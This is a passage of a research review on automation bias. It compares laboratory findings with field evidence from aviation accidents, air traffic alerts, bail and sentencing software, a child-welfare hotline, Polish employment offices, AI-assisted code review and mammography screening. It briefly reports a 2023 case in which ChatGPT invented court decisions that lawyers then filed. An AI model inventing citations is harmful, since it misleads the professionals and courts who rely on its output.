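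A broader review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), drew on accidents, incident reports and observations by people riding in the cockpit on ordinary flights. The observations matter because they include flights on which nothing went wrong. The review credits automation with large improvements in safety, but finds that pilots sometimes rely on it too much and hesitate to intervene. It separately lists other problems, including confusion about which mode the automation is in, mistakes in programming the flight computer and weak manual flying skills.

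These problems call for different remedies. Later in 2013, the FAA issued a rule requiring more airline training in stall recovery, manual flying and monitoring. In 2022, it published *Flightpath Management*, which advises airlines to give pilots regular opportunities to fly by hand. These measures mainly prepare pilots to supervise automation and take over from it, which is a different skill from judging whether advice is correct.

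Pilots may need to practice thinking skills as much as hand-flying. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) describes research by NASA psychologist Stephen Casner suggesting that pilots who depend heavily on automation can lose the critical thinking they need in unexpected situations. The pilots he tested could still scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing a failed instrument. A pilot who has lost those abilities is less able to notice that a computer is wrong.

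### What investigators found in two accidents

An accident can involve automation without involving bad advice, so the accidents that writers often cite as proof of automation bias may not be evidence of it. In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg after its crew apparently intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode, in which the same setting meant a much steeper descent of 3,300 feet per minute. It followed its settings correctly, but the crew had misunderstood them. Mosier uses this crash as an example of mode confusion.

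In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

In July 2013, Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died. The pilot flying had selected an unsuitable autopilot mode during the approach, then disconnected the autopilot and pulled back the thrust levers. This left the autothrottle, which normally controls engine power, in a mode that no longer maintained airspeed. None of the pilots noticed in time how slow the aircraft had become.

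The French investigation agency, the BEA, published its final report on Air France 447 in 2012. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on Asiana 214 in 2014. Their findings fall into four categories:

| | Air France 447 | Asiana 214 |
|---|---|---|
| Following wrong advice | Possible: the flight director may have made the crew think that their actions were appropriate | Not among the causes |
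| Poor monitoring | Yes: the second pilot was late to recognize the departure from the flight path | Yes: the crew did not monitor airspeed adequately |
| Mode confusion | Possible: the crew may not have understood that the aircraft had lost its automatic protection against stalling | Yes: the pilot switched off automatic speed control without meaning to |
| Manual skill | Yes: the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings | Yes: the pilot flying had inadequate training in visual approaches |

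The flight director is the closest thing to a decision aid in the Air France case. Its bars show a pilot how to move the controls, and after the autopilot disconnected, the bars sometimes indicated that the pilot should climb. The BEA gave this only as one possible reason the crew failed to recognize the stall, so the accident is weak evidence of a commission error.

The same crew also failed to act on a correct stall alarm, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The BEA suggested that the pilots may have dismissed it because brief earlier warnings seemed false. The alarm later stopped when the measured speed became too low for the system to treat as valid. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but it could restart the alarm, so a pilot who relied on the alarm at that point would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

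In the Asiana case, the NTSB listed reliance on automation among the likely reasons for poor monitoring, along with fatigue, workload and the crew's expectations. The case is probably the better real-world counterpart to the student experiment, because the pilots expected the automation to control speed and failed to notice when it didn't.

Air defense provides a clearer example of people following wrong advice. During the 2003 Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system misidentified a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 as threats. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, its operators acted on these classifications although they had seen that some of the displays were wrong, and three aircrew died. This shows that commission errors occur outside the laboratory, among people who have reason to doubt the system.

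### Pilots who disobey collision warnings

The opposite error appears in records of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). When TCAS predicts that two aircraft will pass dangerously close within seconds, it tells the pilots to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the systems coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported preliminary figures from radar monitoring on pilots' compliance with the system's instructions. In just 13% of cases, pilots responded as promptly and strongly as the system's designers had assumed. In 63%, they moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently. In the other 24%, they moved in the opposite direction.

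Moving in the opposite direction to a TCAS instruction can be worse than doing nothing, because the other aircraft may be moving the same way. Kuchar and Drumm believe some of these pilots had seen the other aircraft and decided they didn't need to follow the instruction. The pilots may often have been right, since many TCAS instructions concern aircraft that would have missed each other anyway.

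If only one TCAS instruction in 1,000 prevented a collision, a pilot who ignored them all would be right 999 times. That would still be a terrible policy, because an unnecessary climb of a few hundred feet does little harm, while a collision kills everyone. Judging the pilots by how many instructions turned out to be necessary would therefore make them look better than they should.

In 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. An air traffic controller had told the Russian crew to descend, and seconds later their TCAS issued an instruction to climb. They kept descending. The cargo aircraft was also descending, as its own TCAS had instructed. German investigators found that the rules for conflicts between TCAS and controller instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory. Pilots must now follow TCAS in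 such conflicts.

Pilots in the engine-fire experiment followed the computer when it was wrong, perhaps because they had to look for the instruments that showed no fire. At Überlingen, the Russian crew rejected correct advice from the computer, perhaps because a controller was urgently telling them to descend. If people give more weight to whichever source is harder to ignore, the same pilots could easily rely too much on an aid in one situation and too little in another.

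### Controllers and false alarms

Laboratory experiments have found that people respond less often, or more slowly, to true alarms after many false ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for this effect in radar records from five US facilities. The data covered 497 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft might come too close.

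Forty-seven percent of these alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore a true one or respond late, and their aircraft were no more likely to come too close to each other. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

The result challenges predictions from the laboratory, but five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect with much confidence. If each facility counts as one observation, the correlation between false alerts and poor responses would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

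The early responses also make it harder to judge from the records how much controllers trusted the alerts. A controller who ignored alerts but watched the radar carefully would look just as good as one who used both. The cry-wolf effect could therefore be present in controllers' attitudes without doing harm, because they don't depend on the alert to notice a problem. Hospital doctors, by contrast, may never learn about an allergy or a dangerous drug combination without the alert.

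False alerts are more common in some other measurements. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts were nuisances at US facilities handling aircraft en route, and 44% at those handling traffic near airports. For warnings that an aircraft was flying too low, the en-route figure was 91%. These estimates can't be used to test for the cry-wolf effect because they depend partly on whether controllers responded. If controllers ignored a necessary alert, the method might count it as a nuisance.

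In an extreme case from West Africa, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). Controllers who coped well when about half their alerts were false might not do so when almost all are.

### The dispute over complex work

The degree of automation, or how much of a task a system does for its user, ranges from only highlighting a problem to choosing a response and carrying it out. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people perform worse when the automation failed. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

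Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning challenged this in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They had tested licensed nuclear power plant operators in a full-scale simulated control room and had not found the predicted trade-off. They argued that results from simple laboratory tasks may not apply to trained people working with complicated systems.

Their argument is appealing because a student watching four gauges has few ways to recover when an aid fails, while a control-room crew has procedures, colleagues, years of training and many other sources of information, any of which might make up for the loss.

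Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). They argued that Jamieson and Skraaning had chosen an unsuitable kind of automation, measured the operators' awareness of the situation badly and perhaps tested too few people. They also pointed out that the operators' own ratings gave some support to the lumberjack effect.

Their most damaging objection is that the study did not measure routine performance. A trade-off means that automation improves performance when it works and worsens it when it fails. If the more automated system did not help the operators in normal conditions, they may not have been relying on it, and there would be no reason to expect their performance to drop much when it failed.

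Few studies of experts in realistic simulators are large enough to reliably detect a medium-sized effect. Even if the same crews work with both kinds of automation, a study needs about 34 crews to have an 80% chance of detecting one. We therefore can't tell from the nuclear results whether the trade-off disappears in complex work, or from the NASA simulation, which had twelve crews, how much an automatic checklist misleads pilots.

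The dispute is about whether errors become more serious as automation does more of the work, so resolving it would not show how often people follow wrong advice. Even if Jamieson and Skraaning are right, operators could still make commission and omission errors at every degree of automation.

### How far aviation resembles AI advice

Much of the automation in these accidents controlled the aircraft instead of advising the crew. Asiana's autothrottle is more like a self-driving car than an AI that reads medical scans. Flight directors, checklists, fire messages and TCAS are closer to AI advice, and the operational evidence on them is mixed. Pilots sometimes reject correct advice, but there are few clear cases of them following wrong advice.

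Clear cases are scarce partly because cockpit systems seldom fail. At the rates in the student experiment, an aid that failed on one event in 1,000 would add about 127 correct responses per 1,000 events and lose less than one. Relying on such an aid is sensible, even if its users would almost certainly miss some of its failures. AI tools in medicine are wrong much more often. The pulmonary embolism software described earlier misses about 12% of clots on average, so the low number of commission errors in aviation is a poor guide to how many to expect in a hospital.

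Airline pilots also work in pairs. Skitka tested whether a second person reduces errors, using 144 students, with half the crews made up of one person and half of two. On average, crews missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and crew size made no difference to either kind of error. But the second student was also busy with multiplication problems and had never trained with the first, so a professional copilot may be more useful. Air France 447 and Asiana 214 each had at least two pilots in the cockpit, though accident records leave out flights on which a second pilot caught the mistake.

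The same experiment compared three kinds of training. Students who learned specifically about omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Neither telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one helped significantly. No form of training reduced omission errors. This is discouraging for radiology, where missed cancers seem to be the more dangerous problem.

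Researchers disagree about how much practice helps prevent complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), conclude from earlier experiments that experts also become complacent and that simple practice does not cure it. Bhana (2010), in *Trust but Verify*, reports that experienced airline pilots have developed strategies against complacency. These findings can both be true, because pilots get little practice at catching failures during thousands of uneventful hours but might get it from a deliberate routine of checking. Interface design still influences well-trained pilots. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among pilots.

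Unlike most users of AI, airlines also regularly send pilots back to simulators to rehearse failures, and they must report accidents and serious incidents, which independent agencies then investigate. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine will probably find out soon after landing, when mechanics inspect it, but a radiologist who misses a cancer because the AI missed it may not find out for years, if ever. Hospitals that adopt AI without comparable training and follow-up should therefore expect their staff to catch fewer of the AI's errors than an airline's safety record might suggest.

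## What do records from courts, public agencies and companies show?

A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Judges therefore get even less feedback on a computer's recommendations than hospital staff do. They still reject many of the recommendations, and in one American city most judges would have done better by following them. In some public agencies, by contrast, officials hardly ever change automated decisions.

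### Sentencing in Virginia

Risk-assessment software estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime, usually by adding up points for factors such as age and criminal record. Virginia introduced it statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug offenses, theft or fraud, aiming to keep the lowest-risk quarter out of jail or prison. If a person scored below a cutoff, the judge saw a ticked box recommending an alternative punishment, such as probation, or a short jail sentence in place of prison.

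*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed this recommendation in only 44% of cases. They could ignore it without giving a reason because the usual sentence still complied with the state's guidelines.

The recommendation did influence some decisions. People who scored just below the cutoff were very similar to those who scored just above it, but they were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. (Most of these convictions came from guilty pleas, so prosecutors were partly responsible for the sentences.)

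It is hard to say whether judges were wrong to reject the advice so often. The software did not clearly reduce reoffending, and the main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that judges rejected the advice because they knew something about a person's risk that the software didn't. The researchers built an alternative risk score to check whether the judges' departures from the advice matched a better measure of risk, and found no match. This test is limited because the alternative score used much the same records as the original, so it could not capture what a judge learned in the courtroom.

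Age explains more, because judges have traditionally been lenient with young people, whom they consider less culpable, while the score treats youth as a risk. Being under 30 added 13 points to a person's score, and five or more previous adult incarcerations added 9. Judges were 6 to 7 points more likely to give an alternative punishment to someone under 23 than to an older person with the same score and the same guideline sentence. A judge who gives an alternative punishment to a 20-year-old with a high score may fully accept the software's estimate of the risk, so we can't call this underreliance without first deciding what the sentence is meant to achieve.

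Other departures from the recommendations are harder to defend. Among those without the recommendation, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to give an alternative punishment to Black defendants than to white defendants with similar scores. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study in which judges disproportionately rejected probation recommendations for low-risk Black defendants, whose jail terms averaged a month longer than those of similar white defendants.

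#### The effect of an empty box

Virginia's software could recommend leniency for nonviolent offenders but not harsher sentences, yet their overall incarceration rate did not change. Stevenson and Doleac infer that judges became harsher toward people the software did not recommend for leniency. Judges may have read the missing recommendation as a warning, although it meant only that a person was outside the lowest-risk group. Similarly, students in the prescribing experiment seemed to assume that a drug was safe if the software hadn't flagged it.

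The opposite happened with a separate tool for sex offenders, which could only raise the maximum sentence. After Virginia introduced it, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover. Several judges told them that being able to cite the score as a second opinion made it easier to release someone. Like the radiologists who would follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, these judges could act on the tool's output without trusting it more than their own judgment.

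#### Declining use

Judges gave alternative punishments to 45–50% of low-risk offenders in the early years and 35–40% later. The difference in sentences at the cutoff was also largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. Judges may have tried the software and found it unhelpful, or stopped noticing it once the training sessions were over. An evaluation that stopped after two years would have exaggerated the software's influence, and most laboratory experiments last only an hour or two.

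The judges had some reason to be unimpressed by the score, which explained less than 2% of the variation in reoffending among people who were not incarcerated. Still, the reconviction rate was about 14 percentage points higher in the tenth with the highest scores than in the tenth with the lowest. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, 38% of Virginia judges said they relied primarily on judicial experience.

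As in Virginia, judges in Kentucky and Pennsylvania often did not follow risk tools. In Kentucky, the median judge overruled the default set by a pretrial tool about two thirds of the time, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018). *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing tool introduced in 2020.

### Bail judges who would do better to follow the software

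Bail decisions are a better test than sentencing because the judge's task is narrower. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges must by law consider only whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, software recommended release or detention.

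| Recommendation | Share of cases | Judge overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| Detain | 16% | 54% |
| Release | 84% | 12% |
| All cases | 100% | 18% |

Comparing rearrest rates alone would be unfair to lenient judges, who release riskier people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the software at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of those released miss court or are arrested again. Releasing the 80% with the lowest software scores instead might have reduced that misconduct rate to 15%. The judge's choices would then have raised the rate by 3 percentage points.

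The judge kept some of those low-scoring defendants in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the judges saw similar groups of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. Angelova and colleagues used the pattern across judges to estimate what would happen if all of those defendants were released.

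In this study, judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the software would have done alone, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override. This is good evidence of underreliance, and it fits the laboratory prediction that a person with an accurate aid will often do worse than the aid by itself.

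The judges would have found this hard to see from their own cases. High-risk defendants whom judges released against the software's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be arrested again than low-risk defendants released in line with it. Given the average misconduct rate, this implies that about 70% of the high-risk defendants did neither, so a judge looking back would find that most of these releases had turned out well. To see the harm, the judge would have to compare these defendants with the ones who could have been released instead.

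The other 10% of judges beat the software. They had about as many years of experience as their colleagues, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

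Judges could have had other aims despite the law, as in Virginia, but a wish to be lenient with young defendants is unlikely to explain the judges' poor performance here. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates or only violent arrests, and when they looked separately at defendants of different ages and races.

Judges who override often can still be influenced by advice. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges saw recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. The influence varies a lot between judges. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while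 22% followed them more than 70% of the time.

Following recommendations more often also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) report in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal, while defendants' misconduct rates barely changed.

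### The hotline that displayed the wrong scores

The court studies compare judges with software that worked as intended. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied how people at a child-welfare hotline responded when their software malfunctioned.

Staff at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send someone to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them software that scored each case from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that a child would be removed from home or become the subject of another call. If the estimated risk of removal was high enough, the screen labeled the case a "mandatory screen-in". Staff could still decide not to investigate these cases, but they needed a supervisor's approval.

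The fault described earlier made the software miscalculate some scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out the scores staff should have seen and compared them with the scores staff did see and the decisions they made.

This is close to a laboratory design, because the same displayed score was right for some cases and wrong for others. The main difference is that nobody assigned the errors at random.

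#### Scores that were too low

Staff corrected many of these errors. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, but about 30% of the others. When a case should have had the mandatory label, they were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score the screen showed, even if that score was more than 12 points too low.

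The investigation results suggest that staff were right. Among visited families whose displayed scores fell in the same range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and 15% of the others.

#### Scores that were too high

Staff investigated 66% of all cases labeled mandatory and 57% of those given that label by mistake. They followed the label less often when it was wrong, but still more than half the time.

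The 57% overstates the harm, because staff would have investigated many of these families anyway. They investigated about 45% of all cases before and after they began using the software. If they would have investigated at least 45% of the wrongly labeled cases without the label, it changed the decision in at most 12 of every 100 such cases.

Below the top range of scores, staff showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high. They investigated those cases about as often as cases for which the same score was correct. This is the reverse of the mammography experiments, in which readers coped better with the AI's false alarms than with its misses. An alarming phone call may have made staff doubt a low score, whereas an unremarkable call gave them less reason to doubt a high one, since the score could reflect something worrying in the family's past. Staff may also have thought an unnecessary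 visit was a smaller mistake than leaving a child in danger.

#### What let staff notice

De-Arteaga and colleagues give several likely reasons for the staff's success. Staff heard the call, which the software did not take into account. They could also look up the family's history in the county's records, which remained correct when the software's copy was wrong. And they had learned to make these decisions before the software existed, so people hired later might not do as well.

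The software displayed a score without the information behind it. Showing that information might have exposed the fault, because staff would have seen zeros where they expected a history of earlier calls. But it might also have persuaded them that they no longer needed to open the records.

Staff may not have noticed the errors. Someone who forms an opinion from the call and the records, then gives the score modest weight, will partly correct a bad score without suspecting it is wrong. None of the data show what staff thought of the scores.

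Before the software was introduced, staff investigated 58% of the cases that would have deserved a mandatory label, and afterward they investigated 71%. If the scores and labels on the screen caused that rise, cases with wrongly low scores should not have shared in it, but apparently they did. Perhaps the software changed how staff thought about risk in general, or perhaps there were too few badly underestimated cases to reveal a difference.

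The study is still strong evidence that professionals will not usually follow a computer when doing so would be a serious mistake. The professionals it studied had information independent of the computer, and they used it.

### Agencies where officials almost never disagree

In 2014, Poland began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups by "employment potential". About a third went into the lowest group, which had no access to most kinds of help and no right of appeal. Counselors could change a person's group but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

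Counselors knew they could change a classification, and almost half of them had done so at least once. But they had to type a justification each time, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change, which the ministry could then inspect. Counselors also had little time for each person. They had an average of 234 unemployed people each in 2014, and at the end of that year the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes.

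The 0.58% figure misses much of the counselors' influence, so it doesn't by itself show extreme automation bias. The software calculated its result from the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and counselors filled in the other 16 after talking to the person, who couldn't see the list of possible answers. Some counselors skipped questions when they thought they knew the answer.

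Counselors also had to force people's circumstances into categories that did not fit. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 answers, but homelessness was not among them. One counselor chose "too much competition" when she suspected the real problem was the lack of an address. Some counselors decided in advance that a homeless person belonged in the lowest group and made sure the person ended up there.

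A counselor who picks the answers to get the desired result has no reason to override it. The log would record this as agreement with the software, even though the counselor had in effect chosen the result. We therefore don't know how often counselors deferred to the software. We also don't know how often its classifications were wrong, or whether the few changes counselors made were improvements.

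The evidence from Catalonia is weaker still. Prisons there use software called RisCanvi to estimate inmates' risk of reoffending, and staff make the final parole decision. Staff agree with the software in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, which gives no exact rate.

The Eticas Foundation also believes that staff mostly accept the result by default. It cites a small study of prisoners given temporary release in 2010, in which 42.7% of those rated at medium or high risk of violence did not reoffend. Their ratings were not necessarily wrong, since many people at medium risk of violence never commit it. These prisoners also got temporary release despite their ratings, so the software did not settle every decision about them.

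American immigration officers used a tool that recommended whether to detain or release people, and in June 2017 it stopped recommending release. If officers had been judging each case for themselves, they should have begun to override the tool far more often. *Risk Assessment as Policy* found that they became only slightly more likely to reject a recommendation to detain. Supervisors counteracted this increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release.

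The officers adjusted much less than the hotline staff in Allegheny County, even though they faced a more drastic change. The hotline staff mostly saw scores that were nearly right. But the officers may not have believed that the tool was correct. When it suddenly recommended detention for everyone, they may have taken this as a new policy and followed it like any other instruction from their employer. The records don't show whether people followed a tool because they trusted it or because they were obeying the organization that installed it.

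### Managers who overrule hiring tests

Companies rarely publish records of how their staff use computer advice. One exception is a hiring study by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, which Angelova and colleagues summarize. Managers received a recommendation about each job applicant and could overrule it. The managers who most often overruled the recommendations ended up with worse hires.

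Overruling the recommendation therefore seems to have made hiring decisions worse, as it did for most bail judges' decisions. If managers had mainly used their discretion to spot good applicants the test had missed, those who used it most should have made better hires. But this finding is about differences between managers, so it doesn't mean that every departure was a mistake. Some bail judges used their discretion well, and some managers may have too.

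### Twice as much code, with a smaller share reviewed by people

Programmers now receive much more computer output than judges or hiring managers do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It tracked pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

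By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labeled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests also grew 3.1 times. Given the shares in the table, this means that roughly nine times as many pull requests were merged or closed without any human review as before.

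The details suggest that reviewers were mainly short of time rather than too trusting of AI. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, but approved twice as many without comment afterward. The company had 3.1 times as much work but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

Reviewers were not especially lenient toward AI, either. He and colleagues compared AI-authored pull requests with others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The AI-authored ones were about as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments. (The label may reflect other differences between the two groups, and by the end few pull requests lacked it.)

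Despite the lighter review, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they acknowledge that these measures miss many defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. Someone has to notice a problem before undoing the change that caused it, so if people review a smaller share of the code, they may take longer to find some problems.

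A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, so a silent approval doesn't prove overreliance. To find out how often reviewers miss real problems, the company would need expert review or deliberately planted errors.

Some open-source software projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those written with AI.

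That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. The lowest rate, under 30%, was for those the study calls fleet operators. But people reviewed only about half of this group's pull requests even in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so comparing the group with everyone else today would exaggerate the effect of AI on how carefully people check.

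Another study of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026), found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Developers who did not own the code they were changing got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members of the project. This is worrying because a newcomer is less likely to notice when an AI has misunderstood how a program works. The difference may be partly because newcomers take on simpler tasks, and the researchers suggest studying which developers do which tasks.

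### Invented court cases

Some of the clearest examples of people accepting a language model's output without checking it come from lawyers. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They could have caught the error by searching for the decisions in a legal database.

Such incidents show that trained professionals make this mistake in work with serious consequences. As with other incident reports, we can't use them to estimate how often it happens, because nobody counts the false citations that lawyers delete before filing or that no judge or opponent checks.

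### Frequent and rare departures compared

| Decision | How often people departed from the advice | Did departing help? |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia sentencing, alternative punishment recommended | 56% | No clear benefit to public safety, but judges also had other aims |
| Bail, detention recommended | 54% | Usually not: overrides of both kinds left 90% of judges worse than the software |
| Child welfare, label says "mandatory" | 34% overall, 43% when the label was wrong | Probably, since staff departed more often from wrong labels |
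| Bail, release recommended | 12% | Usually not, as above |
| Polish employment offices | 0.58% | Unknown |

People departed from the tools' recommendations most often in the courts, where doing so generally seems to have helped little. Hotline staff departed less often but more selectively. They rejected a third of the mandatory labels even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so, so paperwork is unlikely to be the whole reason that counselors in Poland changed so few classifications.

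A moderate override rate alone is weak evidence about overreliance, as the earlier example of two radiologists showed, but a rate close to zero is more informative. If the Polish software put 10% of people in the wrong group, counselors left at least 9.4% of the people they interviewed in the wrong group, even if every change they made was correct.

When people hardly ever override a system, an agency can estimate how many mistakes go uncorrected from little more than the system's error rate. Poland could have estimated that rate by asking experienced counselors to interview a random sample of unemployed people at length and classify them without seeing the computer's answer.

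## Which features of real settings explain the differences?

A radiologist in a screening clinic sees far fewer AI mistakes than one in an experiment. The clinic radiologist also has real patients, can often ignore the AI, knows things about a patient that the AI doesn't, and may have used the same software for years. Any of these differences could change how much people rely on an aid, but researchers have tested only some of them directly.

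### Rare mistakes

Even if people behave identically in the laboratory and in deployment, overreliance does much less damage when the aid is rarely wrong. In the British mammography experiment, the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set. According to AuntMinnie, the median reader's sensitivity on those cancers fell by 32 percentage points. That is about 4.5 more missed cancers in a set of 60 mammograms, or 75 per 1,000.

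Now suppose that 6 in 1,000 women at a screening clinic have cancer and that the AI misses 10% of cancers, or 0.6 per 1,000 women. If radiologists' detection rate for these missed cancers is 32 percentage points lower than it would have been without the AI, they miss an extra 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.19 cancers per 1,000 women, or one for every 5,200 women screened. The loss per mammogram is about 390 times smaller than in the experiment, even though this calculation assumes that radiologists are just as easy to mislead.

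A study could easily miss a loss this small. In PRAIM, the German screening study, radiologists found 1.0 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI than without it. The AI could have helped them find 1.0 extra cancers and caused no misses, or helped them find 1.2 and caused them to miss 0.2. Even if the AI had no benefit to offset the loss, a randomized trial would need about 2.5 million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.19 per 1,000.

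The closest field evidence is a shortfall of about 0.1 cancers per 1,000 women whose mammograms PRAIM's software had tagged as normal. That is roughly what would be expected from the forecast, but it could also be due to chance or to how radiologists chose which software to use.

People may also follow a larger share of an aid's mistakes when mistakes are rare, because someone who seldom catches one has less reason to check. In Skitka's experiment with 80 students, the aid failed on 12 of 100 events, and the students who had it followed most of its six wrong instructions. Only one of them resisted all six, and 23% followed all six. The aid's error rate was the same for all of these students, so we can't tell whether more frequent mistakes would have made them more careful. Comparing them with the British readers, whose AI was wrong in almost half the cases, wouldn't tell us either, because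 watching gauges and reading mammograms are very different tasks.

### Rare cancers

Cancer is also much rarer in a clinic than in a test set, and this seems to change what radiologists report, even in a study that did not examine their response to an aid. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread these over nine months, so the share of women with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

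The clinic and the laboratory also differed in other ways, but Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. Other evidence is mixed. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) lists several studies in which prevalence had little effect on clinical readers. But at least one of those studies measured performance by AUC, which can stay the same while readers change how suspicious an image must look before they report it.

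If radiologists working alone find fewer cancers in the clinic than in an experiment, relying on an AI can cause fewer additional misses there. In the British experiment, readers working alone found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed. If the rarity of cancer in a clinic reduced that figure by the same proportion as in the American hospital, they would find about 56%. If the AI then reduced detection by the same proportion as in the experiment, they would find 31%, a drop of 25 points instead of 32. The forecast would fall from 0.19 extra missed cancers per 1,000 women to 0.15.

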